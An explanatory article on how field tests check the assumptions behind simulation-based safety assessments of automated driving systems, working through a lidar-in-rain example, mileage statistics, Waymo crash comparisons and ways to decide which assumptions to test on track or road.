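# Field testing as a check on simulation assumptions in the safety assurance of automated vehicles

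## What is a simulation assumption, and what counts as a field test?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving. A company must show that an ADS is acceptably safe before putting it into service. Most of the evidence comes from analysis, computer simulation and laboratory rigs, which cost less than driving and put nobody at risk. All of these methods rely on assumptions about the real vehicle, the road, the traffic or the weather. A simulation assumption is any such assumption that the result depends on. A field test is a planned test of a real vehicle on a proving ground (a closed track) or a public road, and one of its uses is to check whether a simulation assumption is true.

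A hypothetical case shows how a simulation result can depend on an assumption about a sensor. A car under ADS control is driving at 50 km/h in steady rain when a pedestrian steps into its lane. The car has a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The simulator's engineers set its lidar model to detect a pedestrian in this rain at 40 metres. The car travels about 7 metres during the half second the ADS needs to react, then another 19 while braking at 5 metres per second squared. It stops with 14 metres to spare, and the simulator records a pass. If real rain scatters so much of the laser light that the lidar detects the pedestrian only at 20 metres, the car, with the same software and brakes, hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h.

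The 40 metres was an input to the simulator, so no number of simulated runs could have shown it to be wrong. The braking figure is also an assumption, but the result tolerates more error in it. If the wet road allowed only 3 metres per second squared, the car would need about 39 metres and would still barely stop in time. An assumption can therefore be false without changing the verdict, so a safety assessment needs to establish how large an error would turn a pass into a collision. In this example, that happens if the actual detection distance is below 26 metres.

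### The driving system and its limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an ADS as a system that can do all the real-time work of driving on a sustained basis, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. Choosing the destination is not part of that work. The definition also ties the ADS to an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. A robotaxi company, for example, might restrict its cars to mapped city streets, speeds up to 60 km/h and weather short of heavy rain. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) also includes the state of the vehicle in the ODD, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. An assumption has to hold across the whole ODD, so if the ODD includes steady rain, a lidar model calibrated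 in dry weather is not enough.

Most automated driving systems work as a chain. Perception identifies objects and road structures from sensor data, localization estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving, planning picks a path or manoeuvre, and control turns that into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer designs replace part or all of the chain with a single learned mapping from sensor data to commands. An error in one stage affects the stages after it. In the rain case, planning and control both work correctly, but the information they receive doesn't include the pedestrian until it is too late.

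ISO points out that only a simulation can contain a complete and true description of a scene; a real vehicle relies on sensor data, which may be incomplete or wrong. In simulation, engineers can skip the sensors and give the planner the true position of everything in the scene. This tests planning quickly and usefully, but every pass assumes that perception never misses anything.

### From model to road

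To say what is real in a given test, one needs a list of parts. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a systematic mapping of 235 studies, use six:

- scenario: the fixed features of the road, and environmental conditions such as weather
- actors: other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave
- perception: the sensors and the observations they supply to the ADS
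- localization: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state
- actuation: steering, braking, throttle and the physics of the moving vehicle
- control computer: the driving software and the electronic control unit (ECU) that runs it

Planning is not on the list because it is part of the system under test. The assumption about the lidar involves three of the six components, since it concerns rain (scenario), a human body (actor) and a sensor (perception).

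Test environments fall into a rough order, from those where everything is modelled to those where everything is real. The table shows the usual arrangement at each level.

| Test environment | What is real | What is modelled or staged |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | All six components; even the driving logic is a computational model |
| Software-in-the-loop | The ADS software | The vehicle, sensors, road, weather and traffic, and usually the computer |
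| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the control computer | The inputs it receives, the vehicle's motion, the road and the traffic |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The vehicle, with its actuation and control computer | Some or all of the traffic, and often what the sensors receive |
| Proving ground | The vehicle, its sensors and the road surface | The actors, often dummies or vehicles on a script; sometimes the rain |
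| Supervised public road | All six components | Nothing, but a safety driver may take over and cut the event short |
| Monitored fleet | All six components, in ordinary service | Nothing, but engineers see only what the vehicles record |

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not specify which components are real. Two of the platforms they describe put a real vehicle in a partly virtual world, but they differ in what they simulate. Sim-on-Wheels keeps the vehicle's real sensors and control, and adds virtual traffic. AD-VILS uses physical actuation, localization and control hardware, but simulates the traffic and the input to perception. An engineer could check the braking assumption on either platform, but not the 40-metre assumption, because the pedestrian would be virtual on Sim-on-Wheels and the lidar signal would be virtual on AD-VILS.

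A test counts as a field test of a particular assumption only if the components that the assumption concerns are physically present. Using a real vehicle is not enough by itself, and neither is using real data to develop the simulator. One study in the mapping calibrates models of a lidar and of road spray against real measurements. This should improve the simulation, but a run of the calibrated model is still a simulated run. It also remains an assumption that the calibration holds for another sensor, or for falling rain rather than spray from tyres.

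Proving-ground tests also involve assumptions. If the pedestrian is a dummy that reflects laser light better than a person in a wet dark coat, the test will overstate the lidar's performance, much as the simulator did. On a public road the pedestrians are real, but the test team cannot ask one to step out in front of the car. And once a safety driver (a human who watches and can take over) has braked, the team must again calculate or simulate what the ADS would have done next.

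A monitored fleet is at the top of the ladder but is not a field test in the sense used here, because nobody plans the individual encounters. It can still reveal a false assumption. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, describes monitoring as capturing data in service to validate the assumptions of the safety case, the structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. However, passengers and other road users are already exposed to the risk when the data arrive.

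Simulations on the lower rungs can also be either closed-loop or open-loop. In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's actions change what it senses next, so if it brakes, the pedestrian approaches more slowly. In open-loop simulation, the input is a fixed recording. Suppose engineers replay lidar data from a drive in which a human driver braked for a pedestrian in the rain. They can learn at what distance the ADS would have detected the pedestrian, and since the data are real, this is good evidence about that lidar in that rain. But they can't learn whether the car would have stopped, because if the ADS brakes a second later than the human did, the recording still gives the view from the human's car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of offline evaluation and online, closed-loop evaluation gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

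### Triggering conditions and unknown scenarios

In the rain example, the lidar works as designed and the software follows its specification, so neither is faulty. The car industry's ISO 26262 family of standards covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault. It calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

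The central idea in ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a condition in a driving scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour by exposing a limitation of the system. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Hazardous behaviour occurs only when a triggering condition, here whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, coincides with a limitation, here the system's poor ability to tell the two apart. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the older term "triggering event", lists poor weather and poor-quality reflections among the conditions that disturb sensors and cause errors where perception has a corresponding weakness. The same rain may be a triggering condition for one lidar and harmless for another. Engineers who enter 40 metres into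 a simulator are in effect asserting that the rain is harmless for their lidar.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four classes by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the class of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the developer must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

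A false simulation assumption can put a scenario in the wrong category in this sorting. If the simulated car stops with 14 metres to spare for the pedestrian in the rain, the developer will classify the scenario as known and not hazardous, even though it is hazardous. The team will then have little reason to look at it again. Long drives in search of unfamiliar situations may not help, because the team already knows the situation and has only predicted its outcome incorrectly.

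Calculations that involve no simulator can also rely on assumptions of this kind. An analyst who multiplies the probability of rain by the probability that a pedestrian steps out assumes that the two are independent. They may not be, if people hurry across the road to get out of the rain. Under ISO 21448, the argument should account for any such dependence between a scenario and a triggering condition.

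Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system built to that specification is safe enough in the world. If the specification requires the lidar to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres in rain of a stated intensity, testing that requirement is verification. Validation examines whether 40 metres is far enough and whether rain in the ODD ever exceeds the stated intensity. In ISO 21448, known scenarios are mainly addressed through verification. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include exploration on real roads and long-term fleet tests, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Engineers also use "validating" to mean comparing a simulation model with reality. This is a narrower task, since a simulation with a validated lidar model can accurately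 show that a car is unsafe.

### The reality gap and its two harms

The reality gap is the difference between what a simulation produces and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can make a test result wrong. If the simulation is easier than reality, as with the 40-metre lidar model, it misses failures that would occur on the road and gives the developer false confidence. If it is harder than reality, or unrealistic in some other way, it produces false alarms, which are failures that nobody can reproduce in reality, and engineers spend their time on defects of the simulator.

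False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm. It is also harder to notice, because people investigate a failed test and may trace the failure to the model, but they have no reason to investigate a pass. False alarms can also reduce safety. If a simulated road is unrealistically slippery, for example, a team might make the car brake earlier and harder in order to pass the test, which would raise the risk of a collision from behind.

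Simulated camera images can differ from real ones in how vehicles and road markings look, but such differences do not necessarily change what the ADS does or affect the verdict. How closely a simulation must match reality depends on its use. *2.7 Using simulation*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, says that a simulation of sensing needs close agreement with raw sensor data and an accurate model of environmental effects, but no detailed model of how the vehicle moves. For a test of emergency braking, the priorities would be nearly the reverse. Engineers therefore use "credibility" to mean justified confidence that a simulation is accurate enough for one stated use, so a simulator can be credible for braking distances but not for lidar in rain. New UN rules require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet credibility criteria, as UN News (2026)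 reported.

### Three reasons to drive on real roads

Companies drive test vehicles on public roads for at least three purposes: to find situations that nobody had thought of, to check an assumption that the developer has already written down, and to measure how often the system fails in normal driving. They do not always keep these purposes separate. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) argued for a similar separation of test goals, with the adequacy of the environment model tested separately from the correctness of the driving software.

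Each purpose needs a different test design. Exploration needs variety and has no prediction to confirm, so a team learns little from a drive that turns up nothing new. Measuring a failure rate needs a lot of driving that resembles normal use. Betschinske and colleagues call this kind of test field operational testing, and it estimates the average risk that a system poses to society rather than its risk in a single scenario. Checking an assumption needs a prediction made beforehand and conditions chosen to expose any error in it. A team that waits for rain before it drives has a better chance of refuting the 40-metre figure, but its failure rate per kilometre will not represent normal driving unless it is corrected for the extra rain.

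Checking an assumption also requires measurements inside the vehicle. Koopman and Wagner want observation points in the system's architecture so that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason". Suppose the car in the rain stops in time on a proving ground because its camera, and not its lidar, detected the pedestrian dummy. The car passes the test, but the run checks the lidar assumption only if the team logged the distance at which the lidar first detected the dummy. If that distance was 20 metres, the simulator's figure is wrong even though the car stopped, and the error could matter at night, when the camera is less help.

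## Why can neither road mileage nor simulation settle safety alone?

The most direct way to measure the safety of an ADS is to drive it in normal traffic and count its failures. False simulation assumptions can't affect the result, because no simulator is used. But serious failures are rare, so a team must drive a very long way before the absence of such failures is much evidence of safety. A simulator can cover that distance cheaply, but its results depend on its assumptions.

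### Distance without a failure

Suppose an ADS's failures occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The number of failures in d kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λd).

A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a rate as high as some limit. If the true rate were at the limit or above it, the probability of a clean run would be at most e^(−limit × d). For 95% confidence, the tester keeps driving until that probability has fallen to 5%. Solving for the distance gives:

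distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the ADS must drive about three times the average distance between failures that the limit allows. If the limit is one collision per 3.85 million km, the ADS must drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. The distance falls to 2.7 million km at 50% confidence and rises to 17.7 million km at 99%. The test can continue after one collision, but the total for 95% confidence then rises to about 18.3 million km.

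The distances are far longer for deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, treats each mile as a separate trial that the vehicle passes or fails. Its formula gives practically the same answer as the Poisson formula when failures are rare. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so an ADS would need to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

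The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. An ADS exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing that distance without a death. An ADS ten times safer would still have about a one-in-four chance of at least one death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20% and to show that an ADS is better than human drivers when its true failure rate is 20% lower.

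| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that an ADS with a 20% lower rate beats human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

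The second row is based on the number of failures the tester has to observe, which is (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The figures in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and they depend heavily on how large the improvement is. If the ADS were only 5% better, the distance for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. If it cut deaths by 80%, the chance of showing that it is superior within about 580 million miles would be better than 80% under the Poisson model.

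Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". This is clearly true for deaths if the evidence must exist before release. It is less clear for injuries and ordinary crashes, because a large fleet can now cover the distances in the table within months. Statistical methods that use prior evidence or near misses can reduce the distance needed, but they require extra assumptions, which the University of York wants developers to confirm by other means.

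### What a software update or a new city does to the count

The formula treats every kilometre as a trial of the same system in the same environment, but a software update changes the system. If an update alters how the car detects pedestrians, the kilometres driven with the old version do not measure the failure rate of the new one.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. If a company with a fleet that size released new software every month, the fleet would drive about 17 million miles on each release. Even if nobody died, the company could rule out only rates above about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate. To rule out lower rates, it would have to add miles from earlier releases, which requires a separate argument that the update made nothing worse. The same fleet would pass the table's 3.9 million miles for injuries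 in less than a week, so the problem is mainly with the most severe outcomes.

Waymo estimates that human drivers on surface streets have 0.10 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A developer that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco would face a quite different mix of streets and road users, and its Phoenix record would not show how it copes with them. A short record in the new city would also prove little. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles by the end of June 2026 without a crash of this severity. A driver with the human crash rate for the area would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance on average, but would have none about 15% of the time.

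Most road mileage is also uneventful. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls uncontrolled driving on public roads "generic testing" and describes it as necessary but ineffective at covering rare incidents in complex scenarios. Ten million kilometres in dry weather would reveal almost nothing about how the lidar performs in heavy rain.

### What Waymo's mileage can settle

When Kalra and Paddock did their calculation, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with human operators on board. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

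Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are approximate, worked out from the company's published differences.

| Severity of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

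Chance cannot explain differences this large. The comparison could still be biased if the two datasets count different things, so Waymo makes several adjustments. It raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to police, and weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles.

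An independent comparison found a similar result for injuries. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that US law requires and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This excludes the many trivial contacts that only robotaxi companies report, but it relies on the researchers' judgement. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

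IIHS reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The overall figure is based on just 64 driverless crashes, so the city results are rough. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so the same comparison is not possible for them.

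Waymo's record is still too short to assess deaths alone. Its most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, and three crashes are too few to divide further. At the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of 95% confidence, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. That rate also includes motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The record is also inconclusive for some types of crash, such as head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed. Waymo's cars had 9, against 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. None of these cities has much snow, so neither the human nor the robotaxi figures cover snowy conditions.

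All of this evidence, including the 271 million driverless miles, came after deployment, so a company could not have used it to decide whether to begin driverless operation. Waymo describes the crash data as retrospective and makes release decisions through a safety case and approval criteria that each software version has to meet. Waymo (2026) also points to a formal safety review before its cars go on public roads. Driving on the road can still reveal serious failures long before any rate is measurable. Teoh and colleagues recall that an Uber development vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, that a vehicle from the robotaxi company Cruise later dragged another pedestrian, and that both programmes shut down.

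### Why simulated distance has the opposite weakness

In simulation, a developer can run each new release through the same distance before anyone rides in it, and engineers can create as many rare situations as they like. But the zero-failure formula, applied to simulated miles, limits the failure rate only in the simulated world. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would put the simulated death rate at least 36 times below the human rate. That result applies to real roads only if the simulator includes the causes of real failures in the right proportions.

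Suppose the lidar in real rain detects a pedestrian too late to avoid a collision once every 5 million miles, and the simulator's lidar model leaves this failure out. The real cars would have 20 such collisions per 100 million miles, while the simulator would record none.

Models of human behaviour raise the same difficulty. Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye asked at an industry panel how anyone could know that simulated pedestrians react as real people do (SAE International, 2019).

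In October 2026, the computer scientist and 2007 Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a US claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident was technically baseless (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, "A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"). He argued that simulated mileage is meaningful only if the developer ties it to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

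Sifakis's deeper objection is that engineers have no criterion for deciding whether their tests of an automated vehicle have covered all the possible dangerous situations. Conventional software has such criteria; a tester can check which branches of a program the tests have run. Without an equivalent for automated vehicles, he says, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres, which engineers can verify one by one, but they must also verify the combinations. Fifteen manoeuvres make 3,375 possible sequences of three, even if the weather, road and traffic stay the same.

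Sifakis is the chief scientific adviser to an AI centre at CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company with robotaxi plans, so he has a stake in how the industry proves safety. He does not reject simulation, and CaoCao's project on passenger pick-up and drop-off checks simulated and real-vehicle tests against each other.

The best case for simulation rests on the range of conditions it can cover, rather than on total mileage. According to undated industry slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, simulation can vary a vehicle's parts across their manufacturing tolerances and combine conditions that would be difficult to bring together on a track. A physical test programme covers only a small part of that range. The University of York likewise considers simulation, analysis and component tests the best methods for finding edge cases, which are rare situations near the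 limits of what the system can handle. The same slides note that conclusions from simulation must be correlated with the actual components, which is often hard to do, and that simulation may not replace road tests where local driving habits matter.

Supporters of simulation can also reply that the coverage objection applies equally to test drives, because road testers have no complete list of dangerous situations either. A developer does not need such a list to estimate an average failure rate if the driving is representative of normal use. Waymo's injury figures, for example, are sound evidence about its cars in its cities, although nobody has a theory of which dangerous situations they cover.

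Those figures offer some indirect support for the methods Waymo used before release. If a company's approval process has repeatedly passed vehicles that then had few crashes, the process probably works, and Waymo argues that this should give confidence in its expansion to new areas. But the record reflects the whole process, so it doesn't show that any particular simulation model is accurate. Other safeguards or easy conditions may have hidden a model's errors. A developer expanding into a snowy city would still need separate evidence of how its sensors perform in snow.

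Sifakis is therefore right that a total of simulated miles proves little, but simulation still has value as evidence. A simulated run can show what would happen if its assumptions were true. The developer then needs evidence for those assumptions, and gathering it is a much smaller task than repeating the mileage on real roads.

### Testing the assumptions instead of repeating the results

Koopman and Wagner proposed this division of labour in 2018. They thought it unlikely that a developer could validate an automated vehicle by brute-force road testing. They also doubted that simulation and edge-case tests would suffice for full-scale deployment unless developers thought more carefully about what each test was meant to establish.

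A developer could run a sample of its simulated scenarios on a track and check that the results agree. Koopman and Wagner propose that the test with higher fidelity, or closeness to reality, should also explicitly check the assumptions and simplifications of the lower-fidelity one. A detailed simulation could check a simpler one in this way, and a real vehicle could check the detailed simulation.

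They separate five test goals, which are to check the requirements, the model of the environment, the correctness of the driving software, its robustness, and the sufficiency of the test scenarios. A collision-free drive is weak evidence on all five because it doesn't show which of them it tested.

Suppose a team has simulated 10,000 scenarios and the car passed every one. In 100 of them, a pedestrian steps out in steady rain. All 100 assume that the car detects the pedestrian at 40 metres, but the true distance is 20 metres and the car needs 26 metres to stop.

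If the team picks 50 scenarios at random and repeats them on a track, there is a 60% chance that none of them includes a pedestrian in the rain. The track results would then match the simulation, and the team would miss the error. For a 95% chance of including at least one such scenario, the team would have to repeat about 300. Ordinary driving would take far longer. If a pedestrian steps out in steady rain once every 500,000 km, the team would have to drive about 1.5 million km for a 95% chance of encountering the situation at least once.

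To check the assumption, the team can drive towards a pedestrian dummy in artificial rain, starting 100 metres away, and log the distance at which the lidar first detects it. Thirty approaches add up to 3 km of driving. Each one produces a measurement even if the car stops safely, whereas a count of collisions might stay at zero for a very long time. If the lidar first detects the dummy at around 20 metres, the team can no longer rely on the passes in any of the 100 simulated scenarios, but if it does so at around 40 metres, the team can still rely on them as far as the lidar is concerned.

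The 3 km of testing leave much unproved. Thirty detections beyond 26 metres, counted simply as passes, would rule out only a failure probability above about 10% in those conditions. The dummy and the artificial rain introduce their own assumptions, and the test does not measure how often pedestrians step out in the rain, which the team needs to know to estimate the overall risk.

Errors in two assumptions can also cause a collision that neither would cause alone. At 50 km/h, the car would still stop in time if only the lidar's range fell to 30 metres, or if only its braking on the wet road weakened from 5 to 3.5 metres per second squared. If both happened, it would need about 34 metres to stop and have only 30. A team that found each figure within its own tolerance would miss the collision unless it reran the simulation with both measured values.

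The method also works only for assumptions someone has identified. If nobody has realised that the simulator leaves out spray from passing lorries, nobody will design a test for it. Koopman and Wagner's plan therefore proceeds in phases, with a "driver test" for the vehicle, monitoring throughout its life, and an explicit account of the remaining uncertainty. Road mileage still has a role in such a plan, because ordinary traffic can expose a car to conditions its developers never thought to model.

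## Which assumptions need a field test, and what result would refute them?

A driving simulator contains far more assumptions than any team could check with real vehicles, and most don't need that check. An assumption needs a field test if a plausible error in it could make the simulation show a pass where the real vehicle would collide, and if cheaper evidence, such as a bench measurement, can't show whether the assumption is correct. The team also has to state the assumption precisely enough for a measurement to contradict it. For example, "the lidar copes with rain" is too vague to refute, but if the team claims that the lidar detects an adult at 40 metres when 10 millimetres of rain fall per hour, a test can show whether the claim is wrong and by how much.

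### What the assumptions concern

The table sorts assumptions by subject. Its figures are hypothetical.

| Subject | Example of an assumption | Field observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| How often situations occur | A pedestrian steps out in steady rain once every 500,000 km | Recordings of 5 million km of ordinary traffic contain 40 such events, not about 10 |
| How other road users react | 95% of following drivers brake within 1.5 seconds of the car ahead | 40 out of 200 drivers behind a test car take longer |
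| What sensors perceive | The lidar detects a pedestrian at 40 metres in steady rain | On a proving ground, the lidar first detects the dummy at 20 metres |
| Localization | The error in the car's estimated position stays below 20 cm | A reference instrument shows an error of 1 metre after ten seconds in a tunnel |
| Tyres and brakes | The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared on any wet road in the ODD | A measured stop on worn asphalt reaches only 3.5 |
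| Computing delay | The car starts to brake within 0.5 seconds of a detection | Time stamps from the car's own computer show 0.8 seconds in a crowded street |
| People who supervise or assist | A remote operator answers a stopped car within 30 seconds | With normal staffing, one request in five waits more than a minute |
| Completeness of the ODD description | The simulator includes every junction layout on the route | A drive along the route finds a junction where a wall hides crossing traffic |

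The wording of an assumption determines how much evidence would refute it. One sound measurement of 3.5 m/s² refutes the assumption that the car can brake at 5 m/s² on every wet road. An assumption about how often the car meets pedestrians in the rain takes many kilometres of driving to refute, because one extra pedestrian is almost no evidence about a rate. Finding one junction that the simulator lacks refutes the assumption that it includes every junction, but no amount of driving can prove that no others are missing.

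Assumptions about how often events occur and how other drivers react need to be tested on public roads. On a proving ground, the team decides how often a pedestrian steps out, and the hired drivers know they are in a test. The team can usually measure sensor range, braking and computing delay there.

Assumptions about the people who supervise the system need to be tested more gradually, because the test itself can be dangerous. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel et al., 2019), an industry guide from eleven companies including BMW and Intel, outlines a sequence for systems that may hand control back to a driver. The developer uses simulation to find the worst traffic situations, then puts people in those situations in a driving simulator. Track tests follow, first with a safety driver, then with experts alone, and then with a representative sample of trained customers. The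 developer then repeats the track stages on public roads.

Localization errors may take a different form in the field than in the simulator. When a car loses its satellite signal, it relies for a while on an inertial unit, which measures acceleration. The software integrates the acceleration twice to get a position, so a constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An error of 0.02 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by 25 cm after five seconds and by a metre after ten. A simulator that adds the same random noise everywhere would not reproduce this growth. Satellite positions can also be very wrong for brief periods, so Wood and colleagues want limits on how often and how long that happens, as well as a target for average accuracy. Their reference instruments are usually about ten times as accurate as the system under test.

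Whether an ODD description is complete depends on the place. According to HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), a real location differs from a generic layout in subtle ways, such as a structure that affects the line of sight. HORIBA MIRA therefore wants much of the full-system testing to take place on the actual deployment route. It would not let a developer test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then declare the system safe for a route in Milton Keynes.

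### Contracts between components

Engineers can reduce the number of things to test on the road by using design by contract, an approach Bertrand Meyer introduced for software in the 1980s. Each component's contract states what the component will deliver (its guarantee) if certain conditions hold (its assumptions).

Suppose the planner's engineers guarantee that the car will stop from 50 km/h without hitting a pedestrian. They assume that perception reports the pedestrian from at least 40 metres away and that the brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. The perception team guarantees that distance, provided that no more than 10 millimetres of rain fall per hour and the sensor's cover is clean. The planner's assumption about perception matches the perception team's guarantee, but no component can guarantee that rainfall stays within the limit.

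The team can test the planner against its contract in thousands of simulated situations without any sensors. If the planner passes, driving through the same situations in a real car would add little evidence about the planner. System-level tests can then concentrate on the assumptions, checking whether the real lidar reaches 40 metres, whether wet roads allow the assumed braking, and whether rain in the ODD stays within the limit.

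A contract guarantees how a component will behave only while the contract's assumptions hold. If 15 millimetres of rain fall in an hour, more than the contract assumes, and the lidar misses a pedestrian, the perception component has not broken its contract, but the car may still hit someone. The remedy is then to narrow the operational design domain or use a better sensor, because the software did what its engineers promised.

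Wood and colleagues describe a similar division of work. Engineers first measure the perception system's errors with real-world data or very detailed sensor models, then test planning with a simpler model that inserts the same kinds of errors.

Contracts are harder to use where nobody can write a full specification. Wood and colleagues say that engineers cannot decompose a machine-learned component and have to test it as a whole. A single network that turns sensor data into steering commands has no internal boundary at which a contract could apply. Simon Burton of Bosch, in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), adds that pass criteria are hard to define because no detailed specification covers the required behaviour in all possible conditions. Burton considers real-world tests better at detecting frequent problems and those that emerge from all the components together.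 An emergent problem can occur even if every component fulfils its contract, because the contracts may leave something out. A developer therefore still needs some drives of the complete vehicle that don't target a particular assumption.

### Which assumptions to test first

The order of testing should depend on how uncertain each value is and on the consequences of getting it wrong. To judge whether a simulation is accurate enough, Wood and colleagues ask whether removing its simplifications would change the outcome of the test. A team can similarly ask whether changing each input would change it. The table shows the results for the car that meets a pedestrian in the rain at 50 km/h, with one input changed at a time. The plausible ranges are hypothetical estimates by the team's engineers.

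| Input | Value in the simulator | Value at which the car hits the pedestrian | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detection distance | 40 m | Below 26 m | 18 to 42 m |
| Braking on the wet road | 5 m/s² | Below 2.9 m/s² | 4 to 5.5 m/s² |
| Computing delay | 0.5 s | Above 1.5 s | 0.4 to 0.6 s |

The lidar test comes first because detection distance is the only assumption whose plausible range includes values that cause a collision. Its result can change the order of the other tests. If the lidar detects pedestrians at 30 metres, the car will hit the pedestrian whenever braking falls below 4.2 metres per second squared, a limit that lies within the plausible range for braking. The limit for the delay falls to about 0.8 seconds, which is still outside its plausible range. The braking test would therefore come second.

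The consequences of a wrong assumption also depend on how severe the collision would be and how many simulated results rely on the assumption. An assumption behind 5,000 simulated passes may deserve a test before one behind 100, even if it is less likely to be wrong. No settled method combines these factors into a single number. In slides on the statistics of safety assessment, Popov (2026) lists assumptions about difficult scenarios, the operational design domain (ODD) and trajectories among the open challenges, along with the effect of imperfect simulators.

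The ranking is reliable only if the plausible ranges are. The engineers who chose a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared for the simulator may also have judged anything below 4 implausible, but a vehicle stopping on worn asphalt could fall below that. Measurements from outside the team would help, as would an occasional quick test of an assumption near the bottom of the list.

### Simulation, bench, track or road

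*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) proposes an eight-step method for assigning each test to the cheapest set-up that is accurate enough for it. Every model has a validity domain, the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough for its purpose. The test team excludes test benches that can't run the system under test, compares the validity domains of the remaining elements with the scenario's likely demands, and assembles the valid combinations. It then estimates their costs, chooses the cheapest and runs the test. If the team finds afterwards that any model left its validity domain, it discards the result, revises the demands and selects again.

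In the paper's example, a vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 120 km/h. The team expects the car to brake gently, with almost no sideways acceleration, so it chooses a hardware-in-the-loop bench with a simple vehicle model. That model is valid for sideways acceleration up to 3 m/s², but the car changes lanes sharply and reaches 3.5 m/s². The result therefore doesn't count, even if the car avoided a collision, and the team repeats the test with a more detailed model that is valid up to 8 m/s². On the paper's illustrative cost scale, the simple set-up scores 3, the detailed one 4 and a real test vehicle 8. If the bench had no detailed model, the team would repeat the test with the real vehicle.

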